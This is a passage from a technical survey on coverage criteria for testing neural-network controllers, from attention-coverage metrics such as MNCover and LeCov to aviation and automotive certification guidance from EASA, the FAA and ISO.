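A proxy can fail where the real controller does not. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) addresses a similar risk when searching for violations with a learned model of the system's dynamics. When the model predicts a violation, the method runs the same input on the real system. If the real run is safe, the method adds it to the training data, retrains the model and continues the search.

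That check removes false alarms, but it can't find failures that the substitute never shows. A linear controller that sees only the current readings has no latch and no running sum. If Synthify replaced an LSTM with such a program, the search would be fast, but the system being searched would no longer contain the LSTM's memory faults. To find them, the tester would need a substitute with some memory of its own or would have to search with the real network.

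### When a neural network replaces a conventional controller

Many of these test systems began with a conventional controller. The *FalsifAI* code repository has a conventional model beside each neural one, with data for training the neural replacement. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2021) built a public benchmark of neural-controlled systems and tried combining neural and conventional controllers. Lyu describes the benchmark as nine systems from seven industrial fields, with controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

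Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, compared two versions of eight systems, including cruise control, lane keeping and a rocket landing, one with a PID or model predictive controller and the other with a reinforcement-learning controller. All were diagrams in Simulink, the standard modeling software for control, in which blocks represent operations and lines carry signals between them. On average, the neural versions had 25.7% more core blocks and 20.5% more connections. Yusuf and Gaaloul treat higher counts as a sign that a system is more likely to be unstable, but a count of blocks can't establish that or measure what the network has learned.

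The blocks around the network matter when the controller needs memory. A feed-forward network that replaces a PID controller keeps no running sum, so the engineers must either do without the sum or compute it in a separate block and feed it to the network as an input. In the second case, a windup fault would be in the diagram around the network. Tests that achieve full neuron coverage might still miss it, because every neuron can be active while the sum is still small.

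## 2022 to 2026: covering attention

A transformer controller's memory is a window of recent observations, and attention sets how much each observation contributes to the next action. A tester would therefore want to know which parts of the window the controller has used, and when. Neuron coverage doesn't record this. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues list only one criterion specific to transformer internals, and it was designed for language models.

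### A bin for every pair of positions

*White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) proposed the coverage criterion MNCover for networks that classify text. Such a network splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each token occupies one position in the window. Every layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own attention weights.

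MNCover measures two kinds of value. Word-level units are the entries of the vector that a layer computes for each position. Attention-level units are the attention weights themselves, one for each ordered pair of positions in each head. As in k-multisection coverage, the tests must reach every section, or bin, of each value's range in the training data. Write W and A for the total numbers of word-level and attention bins, and $W_T$ and $A_T$ for the numbers the tests have covered. Before any masking, coverage is

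$$\text{Cover}(T)=\frac{W_T+\lambda A_T}{W+\lambda A},$$

where λ sets how much the attention bins count.

The number of attention weights grows with the square of the window's length. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. With 128 positions, it has 128 × 128 × 12 × 12 attention weights, or about 2.4 million. It has 128 × 768 × 13 word-level units, or about 1.3 million, though Sekhon and colleagues give about 0.1 million because of an arithmetic error. The table shows the effect of a longer window.

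| Positions | Word-level units | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.3 million | 2.4 million |
| 256 | 2.6 million | 9.4 million |
| 512 | 5.1 million | 37.7 million |

With ten bins per value, all these numbers are ten times as large. A controller could be much smaller. One with four layers of four heads and a window of 20 steps has 6,400 attention weights, but the same controller has 5.76 million if the window covers a minute at ten steps a second.

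### Masks that shorten the list

Many of these values have little to do with the network's task, so MNCover drops them using two masks, one for the words that matter and one for the pairs of words that matter. To learn the masks, Sekhon and colleagues insert a layer between the word vectors and the rest of the network. This layer can delete words and the links between them. They keep the network's own weights fixed and train the new layer to use few links while preserving the network's predictions. Bins that belong to unimportant words or pairs then no longer count as covered.

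The published formula, however, applies the masks to the covered bins but not to the total. If the masks drop half the bins, the score cannot exceed 50%, even when the tests cover every remaining bin.

The masks would also have to be redefined for control, because they refer to words in a vocabulary and a controller receives measurements such as 52.3 meters. A tester could instead mask by sensor or by the age of a reading. Training would still favor common situations, because a mask that hides an alarm occurring in 1% of the data preserves most of the predictions. DeepStellar's grid can lose a rare emergency signal for a similar reason.

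### Smaller test sets, but not clearly better ones

Sekhon and colleagues tried MNCover on BERT and a related network, RoBERTa. They used tests from CheckList, a tool that generates many similar sentences, for example by adding typos or changing names. From up to 1,500 tests of each kind, they kept only those that raised coverage by more than a chosen threshold. They report that this made the test sets 64% smaller on average and improved failure detection by 13%.

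The second figure is the percentage-point increase in the share of tests that fail, for BERT on film reviews. Sekhon and colleagues tried ten thresholds and used the best one for each kind of test. The next table adds the average over all ten.

| Network and filter | Best threshold | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, with masks | +13.8 | +1.6 |
| BERT, without masks | +13.5 | +1.1 |
| RoBERTa, with masks | +7.3 | –1.9 |
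| RoBERTa, without masks | +6.7 | –1.1 |

With an average threshold, filtering hardly changed the failure rate, and the masks made little difference at any threshold. The best of ten results can look like an improvement even when the filter does nothing. If 5% of a large test set fails and a tester draws ten random sets of ten tests, there is a 59% chance that at least one set has a failure rate of 20% or more.

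A test set that shrinks by 64% while its failure rate stays the same also loses about 64% of its failures. That would be fine if the discarded failures were repeats of the remaining ones, but the failure rates don't measure repetition.

Choosing extra training data with MNCover gave about the same accuracy as choosing it at random. Adding altered sentences chosen by coverage raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.22% to 90.41%, while adding the same number chosen at random raised it to 90.45%. On pairs of questions, accuracy was 91.03% with coverage and 90.96% with random choice.

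### LeCov: four statistics for each head

Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, avoid counting pairs by summarizing the output of each head. This output is a vector, the weighted average that attention computes. For a vector with entries $v_1$ to $v_d$, the four statistics are

$$\mu=\frac1d\sum_i v_i,\quad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_i (v_i-\mu)^2,\quad \text{skewness}=\frac1d\sum_i\Big(\frac{v_i-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^3,\quad \text{kurtosis}=\frac1d\sum_i\Big(\frac{v_i-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)^4.$$

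The mean μ is the average entry, and the variance σ² measures how spread out the entries are. Skewness measures how lopsided their distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme entries. LeCov divides the range of each statistic into sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach, across all heads and all steps of the generated answer.

None of these sums depends on the order of the entries. Suppose a large first entry makes a cruise controller brake and a large last entry makes it accelerate. The outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9) both have a mean of 0.3, a variance of 0.12, a skewness of 1.15 and a kurtosis of 2.33. Once a test has produced the first output, a test that produces the second adds no coverage, even though the car accelerates instead of braking.

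LeCov also doesn't record the attention weights. A head's output is an average over the window, so the same output can come from a recent observation or an old one.

Three more of LeCov's nine criteria concern neurons. Like FalsifAI's instant criteria, two of them require a neuron to be active, or among the most active in its layer, at a single step. The third, frequent coverage, requires a neuron to exceed a threshold at more than a set number of steps in one run, but the steps needn't be consecutive. Five separate one-second holds of a latch therefore count the same as one five-second hold. Only the long hold builds up a large running sum, so frequent coverage can miss integral windup.

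The last two criteria measure the network's uncertainty about the next word. They cover its outputs, so they aren't structural.

### From 8% to 91% on the same tests

Xie and colleagues measured all nine criteria on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether a model answers truthfully. Each test set had 1,000 questions, generated from 100 originals that came from one, two, three or all of the question categories. The results below are for LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model.

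| What the criterion covers | One category | All categories |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons active at one step | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Neurons active at many steps | 70.1% | 77.6% |
| Most active neurons in each layer | 18.8% | 32.1% |
| Mean of head output | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| Variance of head output | 6.5% | 8.9% |
| Skewness of head output | 9.2% | 19.1% |
| Kurtosis of head output | 18.3% | 29.3% |
| Entropy of the next word | 72.8% | 85.3% |
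| Likelihood of the output | 32.5% | 57.0% |

All nine scores rise with the number of categories. Because the test sets are the same size, this is reasonable evidence that the scores respond to variety. But the percentages mean little by themselves. Questions from a single category already activate 91% of the neurons, while the coverage of head means stays below 10% even with all categories. That coverage may be low because of the range the tool set. With bounds of –50 and 50 and means that always stay between –5 and 5, it could not get much above 10%.

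Xie and colleagues also used the criteria to guide a search for untruthful or toxic answers. On LLaMA2-7B, 76% of the guided tests succeeded on average, compared with 57% for three other methods, one of which kept new tests at random. On Vicuna, another language model, the figures were 49% and 43%. The first criterion in the table was the most successful guide overall, although it had the least left to cover. As with NLC, a criterion that scores poorly can still guide a search well.

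Some of these failures may come from badly formed questions. The tool deletes, inserts and swaps words at random, and a wrong answer to a garbled question isn't necessarily a fault. The random baseline should have the same problem, so this affects the number of failures more than the comparison with the baseline.

### Older criteria on transformers

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, examined whether neuron coverage criteria that predate transformers work on transformer models. The study covers six language models, including BERT, T5 and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Four of its six datasets are for classification, and the other two are for translation and summarization.

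Ren and colleagues chose seven criteria that don't take too long to compute on large networks: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, the two boundary criteria, both versions of NLC, and causality-aware coverage, which measures how many of the connections between neurons show a causal effect during the tests.

Ren and colleagues define a neuron as an output of an attention or feed-forward module, averaged over all the tokens in the input. They leave out queries, keys and values, and don't measure the attention weights, so their results concern transformers but not attention patterns. For a controller, the averaging would lose important information. A neuron that outputs 1 at the moment of an alarm and 0 at the other 19 steps in the window averages only 0.05.

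One experiment tested whether coverage responds to errors. It started with 5,000 texts that a network classified correctly, then added either 5,000 adversarial examples or 5,000 texts with similar small changes that didn't affect the network's answer. In BERT and similar networks, the harmless changes raised neuron boundary coverage by 19.3 percentage points and the adversarial ones by 19.8. Across the criteria, adversarial examples raised coverage by an average of only 0.32 percentage points more than harmless changes. The difference was often statistically significant, but a tester could hardly use it to tell a test set with many failures from one with none.

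The criteria did better at measuring variety. Ren and colleagues compared a set of ordinary test texts with two artificial sets, one the same size and one larger, both made by slightly altering a small number of the ordinary texts. A good criterion should score the ordinary texts highest and the smaller artificial set lowest. The criteria produced this ranking in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarization. (The paper gives the total as 44 of 56, but its tables add up to 44 of 55.) They also gave the expected ranking in 30 of 33 cases when the sets differed in number of classes.

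NLC did worst on the first of these comparisons, getting four of ten cases correct, while the other criteria got 40 of 45. Yuan and colleagues had found almost the reverse on an LSTM. The two studies made their artificial texts differently, and the size of the larger set probably matters too. A team that wants to use coverage to measure variety would benefit from repeating the comparison on its own controller.

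### How much does guidance help?

Ren and colleagues then generated 10,000 texts from 1,000 originals, with and without coverage as a guide, and counted how many changed the network's answer.

| Guide | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| None | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the success rate from 15.89% to 20.45%, a gain of 4.56 percentage points. The paper's abstract has the same figure, but the introduction has 3.35%, which doesn't match these results. Neuron coverage alone found only 15 more adversarial examples than random changes, a difference chance could easily produce.

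Ren and colleagues gave each method the same number of tests, but computing coverage takes time. The combined guide took about 265 seconds for classification and about 7,700 for translation and summarization. Random search could use that time to try more texts. Guidance is easier to justify when tests run slowly, as they often do in a detailed driving simulator, because measuring coverage then takes up a smaller share of the total time.

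### Tests of robot policies cover instructions and positions

Transformers already control robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction in words, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the robot's movements. Two studies from 2026 use coverage to test such models, but they measure coverage of things outside the network.

In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested four models on picking up objects from a desk. Their "trajectory coverage" is the share of positions on the desk where the tests have placed the target object. They chose scenes for one model, GR00T-N1.6, in three ways, each of which covered about 86% of the positions. The model failed in 35.6% of scenes chosen at random, 36.5% of scenes chosen to be as different as possible, and 65.3% of scenes that a simple classifier, trained on earlier results, picked as likely to cause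 failure. So trajectory coverage didn't show which search found more failures.

In *OGAM*, Darwish, Yin and colleagues (2026) covered combinations of words. They listed 234 possible instructions for a simulated kitchen and picked a smaller set in which every pair of action and object, action and destination, or object and destination appears at least once. After they removed three instructions the models had trained on, 87 remained. Human reviewers judged that the robot should be able to carry out 24 of these. None of the four models completed any of the 24. In 17 cases, OpenVLA instead did something it had learned in training.

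The same study does use attention to monitor the robot while it works. At each decision, the monitor measures the share of attention on the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, everything else and the gripper. It compares the sequence of these shares with the sequence from a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if they differ for too long. It stopped 87% to 100% of failed runs and 3% to 5% of successful ones. Stops typically came 5 to 12 seconds into a 20-second run.

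This is good evidence that attention patterns contain information about failure in a closed loop. The patterns don't necessarily cause the failure, because a robot arm that has moved toward the wrong object gets a different camera image, which may change the network's attention. They also cover parts of an image, so they show where in the scene the network attends but not how far back in time.

### What an attention criterion for control could record

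In text, the seventh position has no fixed meaning. In a controller's window, each position corresponds to an age, such as 0.7 seconds, and this makes attention easier to cover. For the query that produces the action, let $\alpha_a$ be the weight on the observation that is a steps old. The share that goes to observations at least m steps old is

$$R_m=\sum_{a\ge m}\alpha_a.$$

A tester could divide the 20-step window into four age bands and require, for each head and each band, at least one test in which the head gives that band more than half its attention weight. For 16 heads, that makes 64 items to cover, compared with 6,400 attention weights before any division into bins. Some items may be impossible to cover, because a head may have learned to use only the newest reading.

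A tester can't tell from age alone whether the old observation mattered. A controller should respond differently to an alarm and to a reset, so the list could also record whether the band contains an alarm, a reset or neither. If it contains both, the latest one counts. The list would then have 192 items. One of them requires a head to give most of its weight to a band between 1.5 and 1.9 seconds ago in which the alarm sounded, a situation that a controller with a latch has to handle.

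*RACC* (2026) proposes six criteria for testing the safety of language models. They are based on safety concepts in the network's internal representations, taken individually and in combination. If the criteria were adapted to a cruise controller, the concepts might be "obstacle ahead" and "reset since the last alarm". The tester would first have to establish that the network represents them.

Age bands are harder to apply when a network has several attention layers. Suppose that in the first layer the newest position gives 0.8 of its weight to an alarm 15 steps ago, and in the second layer it gives 0.9 of its weight to itself. The vector at the newest position already contains information about the alarm when it reaches the second layer, so someone who checks only that layer would wrongly conclude that the controller is relying mainly on the present. Multiplying the weights along the path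 gives a better estimate of the alarm's influence, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, although it leaves out the connections that bypass attention.

### A high weight may have no effect

Attention multiplies each weight by a value, so the weight is only half of the contribution. Suppose a head's output is a single number that the controller uses as its acceleration command. The newest reading has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0, and an alarm 15 steps ago has a weight of 0.1 and a value of –30. The output is

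$$0.9\times 0+0.1\times(-30)=-3\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

The newest reading gets 90% of the attention, but all of the braking comes from the alarm.

In steady cruising, the attention weights may not matter, because if every observation in the window has the same value, the weighted average is the same whatever the weights are. A test can then cover many new attention bins without affecting the car. Even when a head's output changes, the change may not affect the output of later layers.

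Darwish and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about what attention explains. They weight attention by the gradient, which measures how much a small change would affect the robot's action, and then check whether the result helps detect failures. This is better than using raw weights, but a gradient can miss large effects. For example, a car might be unable to brake harder than 6 m/s² when the network outputs 8. A small change to the alarm reading then has no effect on the braking, so the gradient is 0, even though the car might not brake at all without the alarm.

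A more direct method is to change the past and run the network again. The tester keeps the window the same except for the alarm, and compares the two commands:

$$I=|\,c(\text{window with alarm})-c(\text{window without alarm})\,|.$$

If the command is –3 m/s² with the alarm and –0.2 m/s² without it, the alarm's influence is 2.8 m/s². The tester should remove every time step of the alarm, because any that remain could be enough to keep the car braking. If the window also contains the car's speed, the edited history may be physically impossible, since the car would slow down for no reason. It is then safer to simulate the drive again without the alarm, though the two drives may differ in other ways.

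An attention criterion could count an item only if removing the old event changes the command by at least a set amount, such as 0.5 m/s². This resembles MC/DC, with the old event as the condition. It would exclude coverage gained during steady cruising, but would require running the network twice.

Even this criterion can't cover an alarm that has already left the window. If the window lasts two seconds and the driver presses the reset ten seconds after the alarm stops, the controller has no direct record of the alarm for the last eight. It may still keep the car slow if the window includes its own recent commands, because those commands can carry the information forward from step to step. The tester therefore needs drives in which the reset comes more than two seconds after the alarm stops, whatever the attention coverage is.

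## Structural coverage in safety standards for learned controllers

DO-178C, the standard that American and European authorities accept for airborne software, gives each program a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have. The more severe that effect, the more structural coverage the standard requires.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
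|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | statements, branches and MC/DC |
| B | hazardous | statements and branches |
| C | major | statements |
| D | minor | none |
| E | no effect on safety | none |

Engineers have to account for any code that their requirements-based tests haven't exercised. The tests may be incomplete, or a requirement may be missing. The code may serve no purpose and should then be removed. It may also belong to an option that the aircraft doesn't use, in which case the engineers must show that it can't run by accident. Coverage analysis therefore checks the tests and the requirements, and it also finds code that does something the requirements don't call for.

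Suppose a programmer has left a counter in the latch controller that releases the latch after 600 quiet steps, or one minute. Tests based on the requirements might never run that long, but statement coverage would show that the line releasing the latch had never run. An LSTM can have the same fault without any such line. If the forget gate for the latch's memory stays at 0.995 instead of 1, only about 5% of the stored value remains after a minute, and the controller may release the latch.

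### One run covers the code

Pei and colleagues executed every line of a network's code with only ten inputs. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write that a single test can reach 100% coverage because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. They work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would have to get such networks approved.

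Stricter criteria don't necessarily help. For example, a program might use one loop to compute every neuron in a network with five layers of 20 ReLU neurons, which output 0 when their input is negative. The program then contains a single decision, whether a neuron's input is negative. One test input will almost certainly produce both outcomes among the 100 neurons, which gives full branch coverage. It also satisfies MC/DC, since the decision has only one condition.

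If a code generator writes out each neuron separately, the same network has 100 decisions with 200 outcomes, and covering them all may take many inputs. The coverage score therefore depends on how someone wrote the program, even though both versions behave identically. An LSTM's gates are smooth functions, so neither version of its code needs such decisions, except any inside the math library.

Code coverage is still useful for the ordinary software around the network. For example, it can show that no test has run the lines that clear the hidden state at the start of a trip.

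### What EASA asks for instead

The main European text on learned components in aviation is Issue 2 of a Concept Paper that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in March 2024. It is non-binding guidance, though EASA can refer to it when reviewing a particular project. Issue 2 treats the software that runs the network separately from the trained model. EASA expects its existing guidance, which recognizes DO-178C, to cover the software, possibly with additions for problems such as memory management, so the usual code coverage still applies to it.

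EASA will initially accept learned components only at level C or below, which excludes the levels that require branch coverage and MC/DC. Level C requires only statement coverage, which one run of the network can largely provide.

For the trained model, the list of checks that EASA anticipates before a team declares verification complete has five items:

- The test procedures are correct.
- The results are correct, and the team has justified any discrepancies.
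- The tests cover the requirements.
- The performance evaluation covers all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain.
- The stability tests cover the whole of that domain.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the learned component should work, such as ranges of altitude or weather. The five items neither include nor forbid coverage of neurons or hidden states, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA doesn't prescribe the tools or processes for meeting its objectives. A team could offer hidden-state coverage as additional evidence, but it would have to persuade EASA that the measurement was meaningful.

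This final round of checks is also supposed to support confidence that the model has no unintended behavior, which structural coverage helps to do in DO-178C. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of EASA's next draft, EASA calls the operating domain a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't trace an output to a written rule, but they can show that it occurred under conditions the system was meant to handle.

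### Operating conditions have a history too

Covering pairs takes far fewer tests than covering every combination. Suppose the cruise controller's domain has five parameters: its own speed, the gap, the speed of the car ahead, the slope of the road and the car's load. If each has four ranges, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations but only 160 pairs, and 16 well-chosen situations can cover all the pairs.

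None of those five parameters describes what happened earlier, so the tests could cover every pair, and even every combination, without ever holding the latch for a minute and then releasing it. A team could fix this by adding two parameters, the length of the last hold and the time since the latch released. There would then be 336 pairs, including one that combines a long hold with a very recent release. A test of that pair could expose integral windup. With this approach, an engineer can explain each item without knowing where the LSTM stores the information, but the tests only cover kinds of history that someone has thought of. Hidden-state coverage might reveal others.

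EASA also asks for evidence that the data are complete. One method it suggests divides the input space into boxes and counts the data points in each. Three sensor readings, each split into ten ranges, give 1,000 boxes. If the controller responds to the last 20 readings from each sensor, distinguishing every history at the same resolution takes 10⁶⁰ boxes, so a team can check single moments this way but not whole histories.

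Another suggestion is to plot the data using principal component analysis and look for clusters and gaps. Like DeepStellar's grid, the plot can miss a rare emergency signal.

### Bounds, noise and rounding

EASA also wants a quantitative limit on how much worse the network might perform in service than it did in development. Its Concept Paper gives this example from statistical learning theory:

$$G<\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(2n/d)+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

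G is the difference between the two error rates, n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the family of models is. If d is 10,000, n is a million and δ is 1%, the bound is 0.23, so the network's error rate could be up to 23 percentage points higher in service than in training. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 1.2 billion examples.

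EASA acknowledges that bounds of this kind are often too loose for large models such as neural networks, and mentions an alternative based on a large test set. Such bounds also normally assume independent examples, which is a problem for controllers. An hour of driving produces thousands of observations, but each depends heavily on the one before. Counting them all as separate examples would give a far tighter bound than the evidence justifies. It would be safer to count each independent drive as one example and judge whether the whole drive was safe.

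EASA's stability objective needs more care when the network has memory. Stability means that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't cause large changes in the output. In an LSTM, a disturbance can enter the cell state and affect an action many steps later, so tests need to compare later actions as well as those at the moment of the noise.

Moving the network from the training computer to the aircraft must also not damage its properties. Suppose the aircraft's computer rounds numbers more coarsely and adds an error of 0.0001 to one cell-state entry at every step, always in the same direction. With a forget gate of 0.9, the total error levels off at 0.001. With a forget gate of 0.999, it approaches 0.1, but only after several minutes, so comparing the two computers on five-second sequences would miss most of the error.

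### A changing hidden state is not online learning

Issue 2 excludes online learning, in which a system keeps learning after it enters service. This doesn't by itself exclude an LSTM, whose weights stay fixed during operation even though its hidden state changes. However, this doesn't mean that EASA has approved recurrent networks, and the team would still have to meet every other objective.

The training method is a more immediate obstacle. Issue 2 mainly concerns supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the desired output, and leaves reinforcement learning to a later version. Its scope would include an LSTM trained to imitate a conventional cruise controller, but not the same LSTM trained by trial and reward.

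EASA (2026) has since drafted that later version, Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. It has also begun turning the guidance into rules. EASA (2026) gives the dates of the main documents in a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, and the trade site Aerospace Innovations describes which kinds of learning the proposed rules cover.

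| Document | Status | Kinds of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | guidance, March 2024 | supervised, some unsupervised |
| EASA's proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | published for comment, November 2025 | supervised and unsupervised |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | published for comment, June 2026 | adds reinforcement learning |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | draft, due December 31, 2026 | supervised only |

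### ARP6983/ED-324 and the American approach

The last document in the table is a standard that two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing together. They intend it to fill the gap between the standards for whole aircraft systems and those for ordinary software and hardware. DO-178C would still govern the software that runs a network.

The standard is still unpublished, so the best official account of its contents is a set of slides about the seventh draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). According to the slides, the first edition is limited to supervised models that don't adapt in service, and to level C or below. They describe a performance-based approach with requirements for data quality and the development process. The slides neither require nor reject coverage of a network's internals, and they don't mention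 recurrent networks, but they are too brief to infer the standard's position from.

The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee's target date was June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the end of 2026, with an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require due in June 2027.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft in the United States, has started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA agreed on how to demonstrate compliance, including evidence about the training data and the network's accuracy. The function is at level D, where DO-178C requires no structural coverage, so the case doesn't establish what the FAA would accept in place of MC/DC.

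The FAA has also described six characteristics that applicants will need to address: precision, behavior inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and completeness of the data. It defines all six in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. Precision, for instance, is how closely the output matches the expected one. This definition suits a network that imitates an existing algorithm, because the algorithm provides the expected output. It is harder to apply to a controller trained by reinforcement learning, which has no such reference.

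The FAA separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change, and its first approvals will be for learned systems. It is also concerned that ARP6983/ED-324 emphasizes the development process more than the finished model. If that concern leads to more testing of the finished model, structural criteria may have a larger role, but the FAA hasn't asked for them in these six characteristics.

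### Road vehicles and general testing guidance

For ordinary automotive software, ISO 26262 has a scheme similar to aviation's. It recommends statement coverage, branch coverage and MC/DC, with the strength of each recommendation depending on the safety level. MC/DC gets the strongest recommendation only at the highest level.

ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in December 2024, extends this work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. ISO sells the full text and offers only a summary and a short preview for free. According to the summary, the document addresses unsafe vehicle behavior caused by systematic errors, random hardware errors or "output insufficiencies" in AI components. An output insufficiency could be a braking command that comes too late even though the network runs as its developers built it. An earlier ISO description of the project also lists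 data completeness, verification methods and the evidence for a safety argument. These summaries don't show whether the full text requires, permits or casts doubt on neuron coverage, or how it treats recurrent networks and learning on the road, so a manufacturer would need to check the full text before citing it on these points.

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 guide to testing AI-based systems, explicitly describes neuron coverage and several other measures for neural networks, including the sign-sign coverage that Sun and colleagues adapted from MC/DC. But the guide is a technical report, which provides information and can't impose requirements. If a customer's contract cites it and requires 80% neuron coverage, the 80% is the customer's own requirement. Sun and colleagues designed sign-sign coverage for feed-forward networks, so its inclusion in the guide is not evidence that it suits an LSTM.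 ISO and IEC have since started a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, so the 2020 report may not reflect their current advice.
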